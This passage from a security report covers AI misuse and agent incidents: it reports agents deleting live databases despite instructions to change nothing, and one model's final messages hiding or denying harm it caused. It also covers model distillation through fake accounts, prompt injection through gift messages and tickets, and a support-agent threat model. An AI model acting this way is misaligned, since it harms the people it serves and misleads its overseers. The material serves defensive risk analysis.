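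Spreading requests over many accounts makes each account look more normal. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account, which should stand out. Xiaomi's figures come to only about 13 requests per account per day, which a programmer could send in a morning. A limit on each account wouldn't have stopped Xiaomi, so the provider had to work out which accounts belonged together. Banning accounts in bulk wasn't enough either. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

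The companies particularly wanted the text of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from them. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. This shows that a real attacker can make thousands of attempts. Alibaba added the same prompt to every request in its extraction system. Requests containing this prompt probably outnumber all the conversational attacks in Anthropic's report.

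In September 2026, three US security agencies made similar allegations, accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate, but objects to companies using it secretly and without permission, often through fake accounts and stolen payment cards. The officials' defence of the technique doesn't address that objection.

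Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind its attributions. Google (2026) has also reported that private companies around the world frequently try to extract its models' abilities. Google's report supports the claim that the practice is common, but not Anthropic's claims about what particular companies did.

### Prompt injection and stolen keys

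In most of these cases, the attacker is the user and the victims are other people. A company with its own AI product can learn more from the case of a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies directly. Anthropic says this attacker planted instructions in a system that one AI vendor used for automated testing. The system then revealed the vendor's keys for several providers' models, and the attacker used them to continue attacking the vendor and other targets.

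If Anthropic's account is right, prompt injection has caused real harm. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in around four days, with small adjustments for each. That resembles one attempt on each of many systems more than a long conversation with one. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded.

Other attackers search websites, mobile apps and chatbots for keys that companies have accidentally exposed. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. If the imaginary shop left its key in its mobile app, a stranger could use it for hacking at the shop's expense and under its name. Testing the shop's chatbot for jailbreaks wouldn't reveal this risk.

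### Prompts shared online in 2022 and 2023

Many early jailbreaks were single prompts that anyone could copy, add a request to and send. For *Do Anything Now*, a 2024 study named after a famous example, Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023.

The study found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. One of the most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days.

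The collection doesn't show how many people used the prompts or what for. It also over-represents single-turn attacks, because a prompt is much easier to share than a conversation that depends on the model's replies.

### Which attackers get noticed

Provider reports probably have the opposite bias, toward long and notable campaigns. Anthropic says that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Investigators also have more chances to notice a campaign that lasts for months than a person who gets one harmful answer and never returns, and the campaign gives them more to write about.

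The largest collection of cases doesn't settle the question either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail, so the 832 aren't a random sample even of banned users. About 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, where long sessions are normal for honest users too. The paper sorts 13,873 actions by hacking technique, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, and not by how the attacker got Claude to help.

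A single provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The 2025 report of the same name gives the example of a covert influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

Attackers who run downloaded models on their own computers don't appear in providers' records, but the organisations they attack can collect some evidence. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that ask a visiting agent for information, such as a written explanation of a change, before giving it what it wants. They could tell from the answers which of 15 models was behind an attack about 90% of the time. Widespread use of such decoys could show how many attacks rely on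 models that no provider monitors, but not how the attackers got those models to cooperate, because the defender can't see the attacker's prompts.

The providers' interests may also affect how they describe these cases. They want customers and governments to see them as vigilant, and Anthropic's report supports measures the company already favours, such as checking users' identities and limiting some abilities to trusted users. The report's admissions of failure are more credible because they don't help Anthropic's image. It admits that Claude wrote the police report after first refusing, and that the operator of the virology platform regained access within days of a ban.

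### What providers could publish

To find out how often attackers use each strategy, a provider could review a random sample of conversations, including ones that its detectors hadn't flagged. For each harmful conversation, reviewers would record:

- whether the first message worked, and if not, which one did
- how many times the model refused, and what the attacker changed afterwards
- whether the requests became more serious
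- whether other sessions or accounts were part of the same project
- whether the provider's detectors had noticed it

The unflagged conversations matter because even if only a tiny share of them contain successful attacks, the total can be large. Suppose reviewers find three successful attacks among 10,000 unflagged conversations, and the provider handles 100 million such conversations a week. The best estimate would be 30,000 unnoticed attacks a week, with a 95% range of about 6,000 to 88,000. But three cases would be far too few to compare strategies. Finding about 300 would require sampling a million conversations, so the provider would need a model to screen them first and people to check samples of what the model accepted and rejected.

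The provider would also have to say whether it was counting conversations or attackers. If one attacker splits a project over 900 conversations and 100 other people each send one jailbreak prompt, task splitting accounts for 90% of the harmful conversations, even though 99% of the attackers used a single prompt. A company needs the first figure to decide which conversations to monitor and the second to decide which attackers to expect.

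Providers could publish these totals without revealing private conversations or working jailbreaks. To make the totals comparable, providers would have to agree on the categories and fill them in every time. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found that most reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse, contain only basic facts, and that contributors fill in optional fields, such as the attacker's intent, inconsistently.

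## Incident and vulnerability records

Public databases cover a wider range of failures than providers' reports do, including many with no attacker. They contain two kinds of record that people easily confuse. Incident records describe what happened and whom it affected, while vulnerability records describe weaknesses that someone has found but perhaps nobody has exploited.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 public reports from 2022 to September 2026 involving AI agents, including some self-driving machines. It counts harm only if a real party suffered the consequences.

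| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempts in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, counts as demonstrated because nobody has documented harm to a customer. By contrast, Replit's coding agent caused harm in July 2025, when it deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

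More than half of the records come from disclosures and demonstrations, so the share of records that involve real harm depends heavily on how much researchers publish. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Excluding it raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

### Accidents and attacks among 199 incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI to collect reports of agent incidents and test their causes. Language models did most of the searching and labelling, with checks by other models, code and people. The researchers found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They compared each record with the most detailed source available, corrected 76, and found that the sources contradicted two. One of the two had a headline blaming an AI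 agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

The team kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were researchers' demonstrations on shipped products, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

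The demonstrations and the real-world harm had different causes. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections.

The most common harm in real-world incidents was data loss, with 32 cases. In 23 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder or amount. In another 21, it took a drastic step that a company would normally require someone to approve. One agent sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency because it confused two units. Another was supposed only to suggest which emails to delete, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its conversation history, and then deleted more than 200.

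That leaves eight attacks in the wild that weren't prompt injection. Wang and colleagues don't list them, but their catalogue describes attacks of this kind. Among causes that involve an attacker, the most common after prompt injection is a malicious or altered component, with 21 incidents across all types of evidence. Agents can load tools published by strangers, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a tool can be malicious or change after the user has approved it. Some attackers target one agent through another. In one case, a trader sent a Morse code message to xAI's chatbot Grok, which relayed an instruction that led a second agent to send tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet.

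The count of ten attacks among the 72 incidents is uncertain. When another model relabelled the incidents, it disagreed with the first labels about whether six of them involved an attacker. Six is a large number relative to ten, but even if all six were attacks that the first labels had missed, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have involved no attacker.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

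A news report usually describes the damage an agent did, but not reliably why. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, some more than once, for a total of 108 replications. Nearly all had a matched control, a copy of the same situation without the hazard that the report blamed. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

effect = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

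In the Replit replication, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the live system. The software's tests use the same database as the live site and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes the real records. Across five current models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. The models differed widely, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't wipe the records in any of 60 further runs.

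Across all the replications, each of the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in one of 549 without it. The difference is good evidence that the hazards caused the harm, because the task was usually the same in both versions.

The agents mostly failed to recognise the danger. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions that a judging model reviewed, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard but never described it as a hazard before acting. Repeating the user's rule helped little. Adding a warning after each tool output to name the hazard and its consequence worked better, at least on the replications that each model had failed most often. Without the warning, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm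 in one of 40 sessions, and the other four models did so in at most 62% of theirs.

The next table shows how often three causes led to harm.

| Model | No attacker | Planted instructions | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

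Wang and colleagues emphasise that accidents caused more harm than planted instructions on every model. But malicious components caused far more harm than either. When a user asked GPT-5.6-luna to install a malicious add-on, it ran the attacker's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. If we count every replication with an attacker, attacks did more harm than accidents on three of the five models.

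The tests that found low success rates for planted instructions also used attacks whose wording was fixed in advance. Twelve of the replications rebuilt EchoLeak and other published exploits against real products, and these succeeded in only two of 180 sessions. Vendors have had time to train their models against such exploits, which an adaptive attacker would rewrite. After the team restored product details missing from some reports, five of the eight exploits they retried worked against the older GPT-4.1-mini.

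These percentages don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the team chose incidents to cover 38 combinations of setting and cause and built each replication so that normal work would lead to the hazard. They also ran ten of the replications in two finished products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, all in the same replication.

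The reported success rate of 89% counts 96 of the 108 cases. The five current models reproduced 57 of them, another 23 worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 worked after the team changed the replication, for instance by allowing more turns. The 12 failures don't show that the original reports were wrong, because most of those reports leave out what led the agent to the harmful step.

### Why two catalogues disagree about attackers

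Attacks are much more common in Kumar's registry than in ROGUE-AI. Of the registry's 81 records of generative agents that caused real harm, 44 involved attacks in the wild and 34 had no attacker. In ROGUE-AI, 10 of 72 records involved attacks.

The two teams' different inclusion criteria probably explain much of this. Kumar and colleagues include misuse, while Wang and colleagues leave out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. An espionage campaign that used Claude Code as its hacking tool would therefore fall outside ROGUE-AI's count. Wang and colleagues also list the ten attack campaigns separately. Adding them to the harm in the wild would raise the attackers' share to 20 of 82, still a minority.

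ROGUE-AI's narrower count is more relevant to a company worried about its own assistant, while a company worried about hackers who bring their own agents needs the broader count. Neither count gives the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many incidents never became public. Kumar's employer sells security for agents, so it benefits if attacks look common.

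### Checking the OWASP list against 6,639 records

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) gives the figures behind OWASP's admission that prompt injection would not have made its 2026 list if it had relied on recorded incidents alone. Lambros and Wilson lead the OWASP project that produces the list, but they published the analysis separately.

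About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Lambros and Wilson then had three language models sort 6,639 public records into the same categories, corrected the counts for estimated labelling errors, and used them to rank the risks again. Sensitive information disclosure came near the top of both rankings. The table shows the five largest disagreements, with a 90% probability interval for each incident-based rank under their model.

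| Risk | Practitioners' rank | Incident-based rank | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4–18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6–20 |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 | 16 | 6–20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1–5 |
| Use of language models as a weapon | 17 | 8 | 3–15 |

Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.20 for the two rankings. Its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance.

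OWASP gave the vote a weight of 75% and the incident data 25%. The published list begins with prompt injection, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a system more power than it needs), supply chain, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. Misinformation is seventh. Practitioners ranked memory poisoning fourth, but it has no entry of its own because OWASP left all six new candidates off the list for now.

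Most of the "incidents" in this analysis are reports of software vulnerabilities rather than attacks that happened. Of the 6,639 records, 6,297 come from three vulnerability databases, including CVE, the standard public catalogue, and typically describe a bug in a particular product. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, which collects news of harms and controversies involving AI. The models classified 2,394 of the records as outside all 20 categories, often because the system involved wasn't a language model.

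OWASP, like Lambros and Wilson, attributes the low number of recorded injections to good defences. Defences could explain a shortage of attacks, but they explain a shortage of database entries less well, because a vulnerability database can list a flaw that nobody has exploited. The number is probably also low because these databases suit bugs that a company can fix in a new version, and a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions doesn't fit that format well.

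The high rank of misinformation is also doubtful. Much of the misinformation count comes from the news-based records, and nobody measured how accurate their labels were. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, as use of a language model as a weapon, or as a way around an image filter, and people also struggle to choose among these categories. One person wrote the reference labels for 1,200 records and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them.

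Lambros and Wilson call the practitioners' ranking robust because relabelling the incidents with other models didn't improve the incident-based order. That test can show whether the order depends on the labelling model, but not whether the practitioners are right about which risks matter, because the records include software bugs that aren't attacks however they are labelled.

### Which reports vendors accept

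A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor first, so vendors' disclosure policies affect what reaches the public databases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

Vendors that mentioned AI risks accepted reports of prompt injection far more readily than reports of jailbreaks. Ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, compared with three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty, but because of these exclusions, a shortage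 of vulnerability records for jailbreaks is weak evidence that jailbreaks are rare.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 260 research papers and with 320 incidents involving these vendors, drawn from a public database that runs to the end of 2024. The policies and papers focused on technical attacks. More than half of the papers were about inputs that fool a model, tampering with training data, or copying a model. The incidents were mostly about what AI systems produced. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them, safety failures and other limitations 25%, and misinformation 15%.

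Vendors were sometimes slow to respond to research. Academics published the first model-copying attack in 2016, but the first policies to accept reports of such attacks, from Google and Microsoft, date from 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. The software company Asana accepted reports of it as early as 2020.

The incident data is also biased because it relies heavily on news coverage. Journalists are likely to notice false stories, which are meant to attract attention, but a company may quietly fix a technical flaw or never discover that someone exploited it. Because of this bias, which Piao and colleagues acknowledge, the mismatch doesn't prove that researchers and vendors have the wrong priorities.

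### Is prompt injection a minor risk?

Prompt injection caused only two of 72 harmful incidents, and accidents outnumber injections by 31 to one in ROGUE-AI's data. These counts suggest that companies worry too much about prompt injection only if accidents and injections are about equally likely to become public. If half of all accidents became public but only about one in 62 injections did, injections would be as common as accidents.

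That would be a big difference, but there is good reason to expect some difference, because the typical result of an injection is harder to detect than the typical accident. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, whereas 44 of the 76 injection demonstrations exposed data. People notice when their files disappear, but they are less likely to notice when someone copies them.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but if an attacker slowly plants false notes in an agent's memory, a company might delete the logs needed for an investigation before anyone notices the attack. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for those logs. In Wang's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message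 left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Agents are also new, so a lack of past attacks is weak evidence of what criminals will do once more agents can spend money or read confidential data. So far, accidents have grown much faster than attacks. ROGUE-AI contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Pustozerova and colleagues note that criminals still prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable. This preference could keep injection rare for a while, but it may change as agents gain access to more valuable things.

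Past harm is a poor guide to what would happen without existing defences. Current models resisted nearly all the published exploits that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, so some of the low count may reflect successful training. The records can't show how much, because 390 of the 487 in Kumar's registry don't indicate whether a safeguard worked. If a company has seen few injections, its protections may be the reason, and removing them could increase the number.

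A count of incidents also gives a lost photo folder the same weight as a stolen customer database. Suppose the imaginary shop expects its agent to delete something important once every two years, at a cost of $20,000 each time. It also expects an injection to expose its customer records once every 50 years, at a cost of $2 million. Accidents would then cost an average of $10,000 a year and injections $40,000, although accidents would happen 25 times as often. These figures are invented, but nobody could rule them out from a count of incidents alone. Unlike accidents, attacks can also target the most valuable data and be repeated on other shops.

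The best argument for giving injection less attention is that accidents can do much of the same damage. An agent with permission to delete the shop's orders might do so because of a planted email or because it confused two databases. Removing the permission stops both, while a filter for planted instructions can stop only the first, and the shop doesn't need to know which is more likely to remove it. In Wang's tests, requiring approval from a simulated user prevented all the harm for all five models, though GPT-5.6-luna completed only seven of 27 tasks under that rule.

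Protections against accidents don't always stop attackers. Backups let a company recover deleted orders but can't undo a leak. Attackers can also look for ways around a limit, which an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to do. In one replication, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, but the researchers' adaptive attack got past it by asking for the balances as an attachment.

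## Building a threat model for an enterprise system

A company can't tell from incident counts which risks matter most in its own system, because that depends on what the system can access and what the company stands to lose. Suppose the imaginary shop replaces its delivery chatbot with a support assistant, an agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends email.

The shop follows MATRA, which Van hamme and colleagues adapted from NIST's general guide to risk assessment. An analyst describes the system, decides which losses matter, works backwards to how each could happen, and scores the results. Starting from losses keeps the work manageable, because an analyst who starts from a catalogue of attacks can spend days on ones that would do the company no harm.

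### What the assistant reads and does

A customer writes to the support address or fills in a form. The application sends the message and any attachments to a rented model, along with the shop's instructions and refund policy. The model can search the order database through the application, and the results go into the model's context. The model can then request a refund from the payment system or send an email. A third-party connector links the application to the tickets and the order database.

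The shop plans to let the assistant search every order, refund any order without approval and email any address. Refunds go back to the card used for the purchase.

| Text the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Tickets and attachments | Anyone with the support address |
| Delivery notes and gift messages in orders | Anyone who places an order |
| Product descriptions | Manufacturers |
| Descriptions of the assistant's tools | The company that makes the connector |
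| Instructions and refund policy | Employees with administrator rights |

Gift messages are easy to overlook because they come from the shop's own database. A stranger could send someone a cheap present with instructions for the assistant in the gift message, and the assistant would read them when the recipient asked about the parcel. Blue41's tester used the description of a bank transfer in a similar way.

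### Which losses matter

In MATRA, the company rates as low, moderate or high what it would lose if someone read, changed or blocked access to each asset. So that everyone uses the ratings the same way, the shop defines low as under $5,000, moderate as $5,000 to $100,000 and high as over $100,000.

A leak of many customers' records would be high impact. Fraudulent emails from the shop's own address would be moderate or high, depending on how many customers received them. Undeserved refunds and mistakes with orders would be low or moderate. An embarrassing reply that circulates online would probably be low.

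An outage would also have a low impact, because employees can answer tickets for a day, but the bill for the model might be high. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Cohen recommends limiting steps and tool calls as well as messages. The shop sets a daily spending limit and leaves this risk out of its ranking.

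### Five attackers and an accident

| Attacker | Access | Attempts and feedback | Goal | Easier alternative | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with an account | Tickets and their own orders | Dozens, under their own name; reads every reply | An undeserved refund or an embarrassing reply | Say the parcel never arrived | Tests on shipped chatbots; providers' reports of attackers rewording refused requests |
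| Outsider who plants text | Emails, attachments, gift messages | Many, but often can't see the result | Customer records, or a way to deceive customers | Send ordinary phishing emails | Demonstrations on shipped products; mostly crude attempts on the web; little recorded harm |
| Employee | Staff tools, perhaps the assistant's instructions | Unlimited but logged; sees everything | The customer list, or refunds for friends | Export the records directly | Familiar from ordinary fraud; little that is specific to AI |
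| Thief with a stolen login | Whatever the account's owner can see | A few before the owner notices; reads every reply | The owner's address and orders | Open the account page | Familiar from ordinary crime |
| Compromised supplier | The connector's code and tool descriptions | One update reaches every client; the code can report back | Data and passwords from many companies | None needed, since the code can copy data itself | Recorded incidents; high success rates when researchers rebuilt them |

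Some of these attacks are less worrying than they sound because attackers have easier alternatives. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can lie, which also works on human staff. The assistant adds to the risk only if it is easier to fool than the staff or pays refunds too quickly for anyone to notice a pattern. The shop already knows how much it loses to false claims, so this is one of the few attacks whose likelihood it can estimate from its own data.

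Van hamme and colleagues say that a threat model for an agent that acts on its own should always include accidents. In their example, a developer asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the word "unpaid" when it writes the database command, so it cancels the paid bookings too. Customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them. The shop's assistant could make a similar mistake if an employee asked it to refund everyone affected by a late delivery.

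### Which scenarios need a conversation

The scenario for the dishonest customer should be multi-turn, because they read every reply and can rephrase the request or open another ticket. A test with one message per customer would miss most of what they can do.

A threat model for the outsider needs a multi-step scenario, in which one planted message leads the assistant to take several actions, such as searching for orders, writing an email and sending it. The outsider may never see a reply, so they can't count on escalating the attack over a conversation. They could practise by writing to the shop as a customer, but the shop's tickets would contain their failed attempts.

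The employee and the thief may not have to attack the model. If the application doesn't check what a person is allowed to see, one ordinary request is enough to get restricted data. The supplier's code can also do harm regardless of what the model does. For accidents, the shop should look at long routine jobs, where one misunderstanding can affect hundreds of orders.

Researchers have studied some of these scenarios much more than others. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 that had run attacks and published their materials. Most of the evidence in those 22 came from attacks on single agents through prompts, memory or tools. Attacks that persist over long periods or spread between agents received less attention. The shop would therefore have less evidence to rely on if it later gave each department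 its own agent and let those agents pass work to one another.

### Working backwards from a leak

MATRA represents each loss as an attack tree. The loss is at the top, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause it, all of which are required. Each objective branches into the ways the attacker could achieve it. To leak the shop's customer records, an attacker must get the assistant to follow their instructions and get the records out of the company. The instructions could arrive in a ticket, an attachment or a gift message. The records could leave in an email, or in a web address hidden in a reply, which sends the data to the attacker when the recipient's software loads an image from that address.

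The analyst rates each route by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill required, and by judging how likely the attack is to get past existing controls. The likelihood of the whole scenario is then

L = min over objectives ( max over routes )

The attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve all of them, so the whole attack is rated only as likely as its hardest objective. If the shop thinks the assistant is moderately likely to follow a planted instruction and highly likely to be able to email the records out, the overall likelihood is moderate. The risk score is likelihood times impact, with low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3. The impact here is high, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6 out of 9.

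Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated the method on the support-email agent described earlier. The agent runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and helps a solo developer run a booking platform. The table shows how controls changed three of the nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Default score | Control | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious customer steals other customers' records | 9 | Sandbox with no network access | 9 |
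| The same | 9 | Approved email recipients only, and data stripped from links | 3 |
| A competitor plants text that makes the agent overload the database | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| The agent corrupts bookings by mistake | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The sandbox stopped the agent's commands from sending data over the network. But the agent's email and chat tools ran outside the sandbox, so the attacker still had two ways to get the records out. None of the controls made the agent less likely to follow the instructions in the malicious email, which it had to read to do its job.

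A list of approved recipients would help the shop less, because the attacker may be the customer the assistant is supposed to answer. The shop also has to limit which records the assistant can look up.

The scores are expert judgements, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, and a drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that thefts fall by two-thirds. The formula can also understate the risk when there are several routes. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, at least one will work 66% of the time, but the formula counts only the best one. MATRA therefore also has the analyst review all the feasible routes together.

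MATRA doesn't rate how often an attacker will try, which is a bigger problem for the shop. It first drops attackers without a credible motive, then rates the rest on whether they could succeed. An attacker who tries every week can therefore get the same score as one who tries once a decade.

### Ranking the shop's risks

To compare attacks with accidents, the shop changes the likelihood scale to measure how often it expects the loss. High means more than once a year, moderate means once every one to ten years, and low means less than once every ten years. Where it can't choose between two ratings, it keeps both.

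| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the assistant leak customer records | Low to moderate | High | 3–6 | How often anyone tries this on a shop |
| A compromised connector copies the records | Low to moderate | High | 3–6 | How secure the supplier is |
| Customers get undeserved refunds | High | Low to moderate | 3–6 | Whether the assistant is easier to fool than staff |
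| The assistant refunds or changes the wrong orders | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | 2–6 | How often it makes mistakes in routine work |
| Planted text makes the assistant deceive customers | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | 2–6 | How many customers one attack could reach |
| An employee takes the customer list | Low | High | 3 | Whether anyone would notice |
| A thief reads one customer's orders | High | Low | 3 | How many accounts thieves already control |
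| A customer gets an embarrassing reply | Moderate to high | Low | 2–3 | Whether anyone would care |

The ratings are invented, but a real company's ranges would probably overlap just as much. Five scenarios could score 6, and the evidence isn't enough to rank them reliably. The shop lists leaks first because they have the most expensive worst case.

Scores this coarse can also put risks in the wrong order. In the shop's earlier figures, an accident happened every two years and cost $20,000, while a leak happened every 50 years and cost $2 million. The accident would score 2 × 2 = 4 and the leak 1 × 3 = 3, although leaks cost four times as much per year on average. The scale cannot show that one high-impact loss is far larger than another. For the risks near the top, the shop should estimate actual amounts, even if only roughly.

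### Adding defences to the tree

An attack–defence tree also shows where each defence would act. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds such trees for a hypothetical healthcare assistant and three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and blocking access to them. Each path starts with a way into the system, such as a stolen login, which then allows an attack such as prompt injection.

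They scored each step with CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. They matched the step to a similar published vulnerability and reused its ratings in the formula

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

E is exploitability, or how easy the step is. The four factors cover how close the attacker has to be (AV), how complicated the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether another person has to do something (UI). A simple remote attack that needs no privileges and no help from a victim scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum. As in MATRA, the attacker takes the easiest alternative, and the hardest necessary step limits how exploitable the whole path is. Impact counts only once, at the goal, so that a long path doesn't count the same harm several times.

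The table shows what happened to the prompt injection path when Nagaraja and Bahsi added defences.

| Defences | Getting in | Injecting | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Protect every way in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Clean up the text and separate data from instructions | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Protect every way in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

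Approval didn't improve the score once every way in was protected, because getting in was already at least as hard as injecting. A company can therefore use the tree to find where it would be paying for two defences that do the same job. Nagaraja and Bahsi rated each control's cost from 1 to 4, and approval was the most expensive because it needs staff.

The shop would reach a different conclusion from the same method. Its support address has to stay open, so an attacker can reach the assistant without stealing a login or breaking into a device. Protecting logins still helps against the thief, but it doesn't stop planted text. To stop that, the shop has to rely on defences that act after the assistant has read the message.

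CVSS works poorly for ranking these risks. Of the 15 attack branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored, 13 had the same overall severity, 7.5 out of 10. They attribute this to most of the attacks being remote and easy by CVSS measures, and to their giving every goal the same impact. They use the scores mainly to compare an attack path before and after a defence is added. The exploitability score also measures effort, not frequency, so an easy attack that nobody attempts scores as high as a common one. Logging and alerts don't change this score, and a limit on attempts would change it only if the analyst counted the limit as making the attack more complex.

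### What ATLAS, OWASP and NIST add

Once the shop has drawn its trees, it can check MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for attack routes it missed. For example, ATLAS has entries for planting false information in an agent's memory and for sending data out through the agent's own tools. The catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. MITRE (2026) also used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw and identify the techniques that attackers depend on, which are good ones to defend against.

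A high evidence rating in ATLAS can justify including a scenario, but the shop still has to estimate how often to expect it, because MITRE's top rating is the same whether there has been one real incident or a thousand.

OWASP's list is more useful for questioning the assistant's design. The 2026 edition moved excessive agency from sixth place to third. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The shop can therefore ask whether the assistant needs the refund tool, whether it needs to refund every kind of order, and whether it should issue refunds without asking anyone.

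OWASP ranked broad categories of risk for language-model applications in general, so the list's order is of little use in ranking the shop's own risks. Prompt injection is first, but it would be a minor risk for an assistant that had no access to private data and no tools.

NIST's risk guide provides a process and a list of possible threat sources, from insiders and competitors to user error. NIST is also working on guidance for choosing controls. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a plan to adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI, including assistants, single agents and groups of agents. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for all AI.) As of October 2026, NIST had posted only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the shop can't yet look up the controls for a support agent. The finished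 guidance would list what to put in place, but the shop would still have to decide which losses to tackle first.

### Changing what the assistant is allowed to do

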